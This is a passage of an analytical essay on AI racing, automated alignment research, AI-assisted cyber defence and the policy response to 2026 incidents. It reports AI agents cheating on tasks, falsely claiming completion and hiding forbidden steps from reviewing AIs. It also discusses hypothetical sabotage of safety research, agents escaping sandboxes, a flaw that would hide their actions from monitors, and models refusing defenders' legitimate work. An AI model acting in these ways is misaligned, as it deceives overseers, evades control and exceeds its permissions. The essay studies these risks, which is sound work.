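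The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. They had also come up with hypotheses similar to those the human researchers started with. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

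Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The flaws were serious enough that these limitations probably didn't decide the outcome. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the main research in both studies, so the difference between success and failure is probably due mostly to the task. The model can search for a remedy faster than people can when it is given a known fault and several good measures of it, but it does badly when it has to decide what is worth investigating or whether the evidence is good enough. METR's November tests support this, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful. For now, AI can speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure,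 but the greatest danger in a rush comes from faults they don't know how to measure.

### Safety results are harder to check

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that a shortage of tasks with safe feedback could make alignment research slower to automate than capability research. A developer trying to make a model better at coding can test the model's code by running it, but a safety researcher can't release a possibly dangerous system into the world to find out whether it will attack.

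*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes this objection furthest. It argues that safety research done by AIs could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of those AIs is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval teaches a system to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones people miss. AIs also make errors that a human colleague wouldn't. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

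Even sound studies can together support a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share weaknesses, and reviewers may not know what those weaknesses are.

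Carlsmith replies that much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Someone who claims to have made a model less deceptive can predict how it will behave in a new experiment, and others can run that experiment. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to look for or whether an overall argument for safety is sound. Experts often keep disagreeing about these questions because no experiment can settle them. He hopes that developers can automate the experimental work first, then use it to test ways of checking conceptual research. In one such method, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge.

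He adds that capability research needs judgement too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the checking problem. Kirgis and colleagues' results slightly support this, since the agents' paper on the ordinary topic scored even lower than the one on personas. But developers usually discover a mistake about capability when the model disappoints, and then try again, whereas a mistake about safety may not be discovered until a dangerous system is already in use.

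The plan could still work despite this objection, but AI would save much less time. In the example above, suppose that six of the 30 months of safety work are checking that only people can do. Even with the head start at month 9, the safety work then finishes at month 18.75, which is 3.75 months after dangerous capability arrives. If AI could do all the other work instantly, the safety work would still finish only at month 15, just as dangerous capability arrives. Better methods of checking may therefore help more than faster AI researchers.

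Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers develop such methods by giving beginners AI help with problems that only experts can judge unaided, then seeing which kinds of help bring the beginners' verdicts closer to the experts'. They also warn that existing methods have no good way to combine many uncertain results that depend on one another, and judging a whole system requires this.

### An assistant that cheats or sabotages

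An AI doing safety research may also do bad work because it is misaligned. In the milder form, it cuts corners to get a good score. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. This is worrying for safety research, where many problems may have no solution.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests, and others tried to disguise a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether copies of itself had cheated, so the true rate may be higher. Chen and colleagues also note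 that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

In the more dangerous form, the AI wants safety research to fail, because success would expose or change its goals. It might do excellent capability work while secretly doing poor safety work, as Agent-4 seems to do in *AI 2027*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds that it could falsify important experiments, insert bugs, or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. The paper also warns that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents once the agents can do it.

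A saboteur would have to keep avoiding detection. If each act of sabotage had an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance of catching at least one of 20 would be about 88%. But sabotage can look just like an ordinary mistake, and AI researchers already make plenty of those, so a developer in a hurry would probably fix the bug and carry on.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers understand the important details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work. They also advise against relying on AI to judge safety evidence without compelling reasons to trust it. This is sensible, but it brings back the human checking that limits how much AI can speed up the research. The advice is easiest to follow when people choose the tests and keep some of them hidden from the agents, as in Anthropic's study, and hardest when AI proposes both the theory of what makes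 a system safe and the tests of that theory.

### A sweet spot that is short or missing

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the sweet spot exists. AI capable enough to transform safety research might already be able to overpower people. Even if the sweet spot exists, it might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, or they might fail to get good safety work out of their systems while they are in it.

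How long developers spend in the sweet spot, where AI is useful for safety research but not yet dangerous, depends as much on the speed of progress as on the width of the range. Suppose the sweet spot begins after 12 months of capability work at human speed and ends at the danger point, after 24. At that speed, developers would spend a year in it. If AI made capability research four times faster as soon as they arrived, they would spend only three months. Such a speedup may come just as they reach the sweet spot, because largely the same abilities make AI useful for safety research and capability research.

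Present systems are probably near the lower end of this range. They can find fixes for known faults, but they have not transformed safety research. They can also break into companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but nothing suggests that they could overpower humanity. So at least some useful help has come before the most serious danger. But AI that can solve the hardest safety problems may not arrive before that danger, because solving them may require judgement that today's agents lack.

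Some people think AI can't help much with alignment until humans have made a major advance in it. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders held roughly this view as of early 2024, and thought that people would first need to enhance their own intelligence, for example by running copies of human brains on computers. That would take a long time and so require a long halt to AI development. Carlsmith supports careful work on such enhancement but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help now. He is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research and worries that a long halt would be very hard to achieve. If a long halt were achieved, the case for relying on AIs to do the research would be weaker.

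### In a race, capability gets the workers first

Even if the plan could work, developers may not carry it out. The same AI agents can do either kind of research, so assigning agents to safety leaves fewer to help the company stay ahead. Capability research also offers quicker feedback. Chen and colleagues could test a method in half an hour because the faults they studied show up in short conversations, but faults that appear only during days of independent work will need much longer experiments. They therefore fear that safety research may improve more slowly than capability research.

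Developers might be able to do more safety research without slowing capability work much. Gan's model assumes that they use 5% of their computing power for safety research. If a company that used the other 95% for capability work shifted 5 percentage points to safety, it would double the computing power for safety. Capability work that used to take 19 months would take about 20, assuming that progress is proportional to computing power. But the leading American companies are so close together that even a one-month delay may seem too long, which is an argument for rules that bind all of them.

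Customers push companies to fix the faults they can see. Several of the ten faults in Anthropic's study are of this kind, and they are also among the easier ones to measure. OpenAI's documented safety work grew quickly in 2026, but that growth doesn't show what share of its staff or computing power goes to safety, or how much of the work addresses dangers customers can't see.

Carlsmith also worries that the promise of using AI to do safety research will let companies justify continuing dangerous development. An executive can always say that the next model will solve the current one's problems. Before its next model finishes training, a sincere company could name the safety tasks that model will work on and the results the company needs before it builds another.

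Even a company that did this would be in danger from careless rivals, a danger that Carlsmith's simplified picture of a single developer leaves out. Sharing safety methods would help, and Chen and colleagues published their software and tests. But a rival needs time and computing power to use them, and a method that works on one company's models may need more work before it is reliable on another's.

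## Using early AI to defend society

A careful developer can't make a careless rival's system safe, but it can help everyone else prepare for what that system, or the people using it, might do. If defenders get a dangerous capability some months before attackers, they can use it to repair the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited. The time between the two is the defensive window, and four things have to happen inside it:

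1. The capability reaches defenders.
2. They use it to find weaknesses.
3. Someone makes a fix for each weakness.
4. The people at risk install the fix.

A delay at any step leaves less time for the later ones. Cybersecurity is the best place to test the idea of using early AI for defence, because two companies ran large programmes of this kind in 2026 and published some of the results.

### Who got the models first

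In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

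Two hundred partners can protect many more people than they employ, since much of the world depends on their software. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme spread access more widely. Vetted defenders could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). Security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike could build the ordinary GPT-5.5, with fewer restrictions, into products for their customers. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This could help places like the Minnesota towns that hackers attacked in July, though a town with no security staff would still need someone to act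 on what the model found.

### Thousands of flaws found, few of them fixed

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table shows the results for serious flaws in those projects as of 22 May.

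| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed them as real | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Across all severities, the fraction fixed was even smaller, at 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

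Anthropic gives some fair reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably also made fixes without announcing them. But Anthropic admits that maintainers are overloaded, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

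The backlog was still there nearly five months after the launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, and its dashboard listed 421. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the total, though many findings were still unchecked and some will be false alarms or trivial. Claude had also exaggerated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells advice on which flaws to fix first, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the counts are Anthropic's.

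Companies move faster when they fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reports that people marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning tool as fixed between March and June, and that software judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI doesn't say how serious the flaws were, so its totals can't be compared with Glasswing's.

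OpenAI's most promising answer to the backlog is Patch the Planet, which pays security experts to check findings and prepare fixes before a maintainer has to look at them. An initial five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted fixes.

### How long the window stays open

The window has certainly closed once an open-weight model can do what the restricted one does, because anyone can then run it unmonitored. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading models in general capability by an average of four months since January. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found it was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It matched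 a leading model from February on short tasks, and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks.

The lag may be longer after a big jump in ability, and Mythos Preview was one of the biggest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British and American test, the newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the top American models at hacking. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

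The window can also close early if someone steals the restricted model, if a rival a month or two behind sells an equally capable one with weak safeguards, or if someone finds a jailbreak. In June the American government blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's limits on hacking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

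Using early AI for defense can also give developers an excuse to race. Defenders get time to prepare only if somebody builds the dangerous model first, so a developer can always claim that it is hurrying to help them. That argument works only if the developer then withholds the model from everyone except defenders, and its closest rivals do the same with theirs.

### How many fixes would arrive in time

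A software fix works only once people install it. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the workload has probably grown since.

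The two figures must count different things, because there would be no median fix time for all flaws if only 26% were ever fixed. Perhaps the 43 days covers only the fixes that organisations finished. Estimates of how many users would be safe in time could therefore vary widely.

Suppose defenders need 60 days to find, check and report a flaw, and the maintainer needs another two weeks to fix it. A four-month window then leaves 46 days for installation, and a seven-month window leaves 136. The table shows the share of users who would be protected, assuming that each day the same fraction of the remaining users install the fix. The last row is a guess for infrastructure that is slow to update.

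| Speed of installation | Four-month window | Seven-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all users within 43 days, the rest eventually | 52% | 89% |
| The same speed, but only 26% ever finish | 14% | 23% |
| Half of all users within a year, the rest eventually | 8% | 23% |

Power and water systems run old software, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table. Web browsers would do better than anything in the table, because most of them update themselves. The table covers only flaws that maintainers have fixed. If they fix only half of all flaws in time, every figure halves.

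Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it before slower users install the fix. If developers release fixes faster but users don't install them faster, some people could therefore end up worse off. Anthropic advises organisations to install fixes sooner and to use measures that don't depend on any one fix, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and good records of network activity.

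### When safeguards get in the defender's way

Restricted models can block requests from the people they are meant to help. Hugging Face had spotted the July break-in with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and it also wanted to use AI to work out what the attacker had done from thousands of recorded actions. This required giving a model the attacker's real commands. The commercial models it tried blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

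Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in-house. The company didn't at first name the models that had refused, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

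David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took the episode as proof that American companies should drop such limits. He was already arguing that safeguards made them less competitive. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that they let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission". In its own disclosure, however, Hugging Face says the refusals are not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises defenders to test their own model and have it ready before an attack.

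That seems right, since a model that analyses attack code for anyone will also do so for attackers. Still, GLM-5.2 was the model AISI had found closest to the frontier, and it had been out for only a month. The short lag between frontier and open-weight models worries defenders, but in this case it also gave one of them a way to respond.

Developers can instead check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate work and describes two levels of access for approved users. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's ordinary models. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complied with 95% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced hacking tasks.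 GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary model, complied with 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2% under Blue. The test used some of the most dangerous requests, so it doesn't show how often a model under Blue would refuse to read an attack log.

Vetting has its own drawbacks. A company has to apply before it is attacked, and attackers have a reason to steal any approved account. OpenAI required individual users to adopt physical security keys from September.

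### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one fix can protect everyone who uses the program. They can also have AI rewrite old software in languages that prevent whole classes of error. Anthropic, which sells these AI tools, hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, but it expects the years before that to be more dangerous.

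Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix 90 of the flaws, the chance is still 40%, and it falls to 5% when only one flaw is left. Most of the benefit therefore comes late in the work, and defenders who run out of time halfway get very little of it.

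However, exploiting a single flaw is often only the first step of an attack, and defenders get another chance to stop the attack at each later step. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so tests on them overstate how well attackers would do against a well-run company.

AI will probably help defenders more than attackers where software updates itself and has paid staff, and help attackers more where old equipment has neither. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of lasting weakness in water and power systems, which fits this pattern. If so, early AI might help a water plant most by helping to design a cheap replacement for its control system, because another list of faults would go to people who are already behind on repairs. The plant would still have to buy and install the replacement.

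### Filters, vaccines and early warning

Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but defences against a pandemic are mostly physical objects, which take time to make however good the design. In January 2020 the drug company Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Instant design would have saved only two days of those eleven months, most of which went on trials and manufacturing. AI might shorten those stages too, by choosing better candidates or planning production, but volunteers' bodies would still take weeks to respond to a dose.

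Detection depends more on information, so AI could help there sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes AI systems that screen orders for genetic material to prevent anyone from having a dangerous virus made, and others that detect outbreaks early enough to contain them. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means there are a sixteenth as many cases to contain.

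Cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne germ, including one nobody has identified. Filters remove germs from the air, and ultraviolet light can inactivate them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would infect three others. Cleaner air that prevented half of those infections would reduce that to 1.5, so the outbreak would still grow. If early detection and isolation also prevented 40% of the remaining infections, the number would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would die out.

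But the equipment has to be in the buildings already. That takes factories, money and electricians, and this is the slowest part of the work and the part AI helps with least. No one knows how long a biological window would last, since AISI says its results on hacking can't be applied to other abilities. If it lasted four months, it would close before a vaccine that took eleven months was ready. Governments would therefore have to start buying filters and building vaccine capacity before a dangerous model existed, which they can do without advanced AI.

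### Tools for judgement and agreement

AI might also help people see a danger coming and agree on what to do about it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests forecasting systems, fact-checkers, and negotiators that can search for a deal without revealing either side's secrets. An AI inspector could examine a rival's records and report only whether the rival had kept a treaty. Such inspections would help the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models that can't tell whether a rival has stopped.

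Both sides would have to trust the inspector, though, and current models aren't yet trustworthy enough. METR, for example, couldn't fully trust GPT-5.6 Sol to report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Trust is also a problem when AI forecasts events with no precedent. A good record of predicting elections or prices is a reason to trust a system, but it may be a poor guide to those forecasts.

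Forethought admits that such tools could do harm. A small group could use them to coordinate, then take and keep power. Tools for making binding promises work equally well for threats, so states might race to extort one another. People might also lock in a decision before they are wise enough to make it. Whoever controlled a trusted fact-checker could mislead many people, who would probably be as slow to notice false claims as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were.

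The argument for speeding up these tools is that order matters here as well, and a few weeks could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Forethought thinks companies will build the profitable tools soon enough, but that outside effort could bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years. People could collect training data, write tests that measure progress, or persuade developers to reserve computing power for them. This is easier than slowing down because it doesn't require a rival's consent. However, Forethought relies on argument rather than a trial, and some of the tools, such as better general forecasting, would also help the companies that are racing.

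### What these defences could not stop

The defences above work best against people whose AI is no better than the defenders'. They could stop some attacks on hospitals or power grids, contain some outbreaks and clear up some dangerous misunderstandings between states. This would remove some of the shocks that might start a war or wear down a weakened government.

These defences could also hold back a misaligned system of modest ability. The system would have fewer machines to break into, and better security at its developer would make it harder for it to copy itself elsewhere. They could therefore extend Carlsmith's sweet spot to somewhat more capable systems.

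There may be no defensive window against a misaligned system more capable than its defenders, because the window depends on defenders getting a capability first, and here the attacker has it first. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests how badly this could go. Mozilla had already searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it used Mythos Preview and found and fixed 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as before. Code that has been searched with one model can still contain many flaws that the next can find. The supply of flaws is finite, but defenders can't know how many they have missed until they search with a stronger model.

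Such a system might not need to break in. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people give AIs control of their companies and then their armies, and no software fix would have prevented that. Nor would one prevent a coup by the people who control the best AI, or a slow loss of human influence to institutions that no longer need anyone's work. If the AI that maintains a country's defences is itself misaligned, it could leave a flaw unrepaired in every system it was asked to protect.

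## Whether a visible harm leads to a change of course

Defences can't stop every harm from a rushed deployment, so the outcome depends heavily on how people respond to the first serious one. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. Many people who worry about AI hope a warning shot will come early enough, and frighten people enough, to end the rush.

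### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who already favoured an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action:

- Likely: such an event could plausibly happen.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the larger danger.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens over a short time, so people don't get used to it bit by bit.
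- Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them rethink what they believe.
- Traced to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Ready policy: people with influence have a workable response prepared.

Few events will meet all eight conditions. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, an event would meet them all only about 17% of the time. The conditions aren't independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to be a surprise. People may also get more than one warning. With ten such events, the chance that at least one met every condition would be about 84%, or lower if people got used to such events.

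### Pandemics, armies and infrastructure

The researchers think a pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but might never be traced to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use an open-weight model, whose developer would have no record of the use. A pandemic might also increase support for AI, because AI would help develop treatments.

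Military uses of AI are also unlikely to prompt a change of course, but for different reasons. Armies have adopted AI gradually and often in secret, so there may never be a moment when the public notices. Film of an armed robot facing a crowd would be shocking, but people might blame the police force or the manufacturer rather than AI itself. If new software let one drone beat ten others, generals would certainly notice, but they would want to acquire the software rather than restrict it.

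An attack on infrastructure can make a strong impression if it disrupts daily life. In 2021 hackers got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol even though the hackers had not reached the pipeline's controls. But such attacks are now familiar, and the researchers expect governments to respond by buying more AI for defence or by blaming a foreign enemy.

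The grading is open to question because it supports the halt the researchers already wanted. They think spending on resilience can weaken the backlash. A government that answered a pandemic with cleaner indoor air and strict tests for new AI models would get a low grade, even though it would have moved closer to recovery. They also think investigators could detect AI's part in a cyberattack fairly easily, but in Minnesota, investigators still hadn't established it a month after the attacks on water systems.

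The largest gap is that the events studied don't include AI systems escaping human control, which the researchers left for later work. Such an escape points more directly to loss of control than a pandemic or a power cut does, and the incidents of July 2026 were such escapes.

### How harm can speed up a race

People may respond to harm from AI by demanding more AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book that argues for halting frontier AI, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a deadly pathogen, and AI companies then insist they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies also argue that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

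Sometimes the companies would be right, since defenders do need good tools. Much depends on whether the remedy requires a more capable model than anyone already has. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists two launches from November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. A company could build something like Control Room without developing a more capable model, but demand for ever stronger cybersecurity models gives developers a reason to develop one.

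Harm can also make a rival look more like an enemy. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 100, suppose an AI incident raises the extra loss that each attaches to disaster from 120 to 150, but also makes each count the other's victory as a loss of 30. They would now stay careful only if the extra loss from disaster were more than 160, so both rush, even though they fear disaster more than before.

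Fear of advanced AI and fear of falling behind rivals were both visible after July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a letter calling for ways to slow AI down. Willison (2026) recounts that, around the same time, Amodei was warning about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. Someone can consistently want everyone to slow down together and refuse to slow down alone. But an incident that strengthens both positions won't slow anyone down unless the rivals can reach an agreement.

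### When the harm is too large

A larger harm gives people more reason to act but may leave them less able to do so. During a severe pandemic, ministers and officials would have little time for AI policy, while work in data centres might continue almost as usual.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a small harm governments have a 10% chance of deciding to restrain AI and a 90% chance of succeeding if they try. The chance of effective restraint is then 9%. After a larger harm, the two figures might be 60% and 70%, which gives 42%. After a harm that nearly causes the state to collapse, the figures might be 95% and 10%, which brings the chance back down to 9.5%.

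However, the harm could slow AI development directly. A war over Taiwan, for example, would slow it by interrupting the supply of chips. That might provide extra time, but the war would do terrible harm.

IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at a security think tank, describes five levels of severity for loss of control over AI. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, they may start to lose that ability, because the system may be hiding what it does and working against its safeguards. A warning is most useful before level 4. OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so people had a chance to learn from that attack.

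### From the July break-ins to December

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed down or stopped, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

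On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause training.

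*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also moved resources to safety. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
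| Anthropic, disclosed in August | Cybersecurity tests by outside contractors, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI released a more dangerous model between its two pauses. On 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, its first model at that level. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards. The same day, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" and urged developers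 to agree on a slower pace that outsiders could verify.

The pressure grew during September. Senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI by 11 September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Amodei published his call to slow the advance of frontier AI capabilities on 12 September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

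At the end of the month, events went in both directions:

- 26 September: President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
- 28 September: The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.
- 29 September: Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and joined six companies in signing a voluntary safety accord. A legal group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission.
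- 30 September: Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on the break-ins, which Altman declined to attend. An official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, although press reports put the start of that inquiry before OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did could therefore have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find restraint harder to sustain when they learn late what a rival is doing.

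OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and restricted internet access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all of those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

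In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), it is the company's first public model rated "High" for self-improvement, meaning it can speed up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant. OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests its new models more often failed to tell users about obstacles, such as a missing file. It added instructions to its coding tool to reduce the problem.

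No federal law had followed by the start of December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and were planning AI legislation for January. The Republican senator Ted Cruz hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China in the year-end defence bill. That effort got its momentum from a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia involving suspected Chinese intelligence, so it shows little about the effect of the July incidents.

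### How the 2026 incidents score

| Condition | Met in 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | The incidents happened |
| Timely | Probably | Nothing suggests that current systems could overpower humanity, but new models may arrive faster than new laws |
| Visceral | Partly | They shook people in the industry, but most of the public lost nothing |
| Sudden | Yes | Most of the disclosures came within about ten days in July |
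| Unexpected | Partly | Safety researchers had predicted escapes, but OpenAI had not realised what its agents were doing |
| Traced to AI | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic identified their own models |
| Backlash | Partly | Many people wanted limits, but few in the industry wanted to stop |
| Ready policy | Partly | A bill appeared in two days, but rivals had no agreed way to verify a slowdown |

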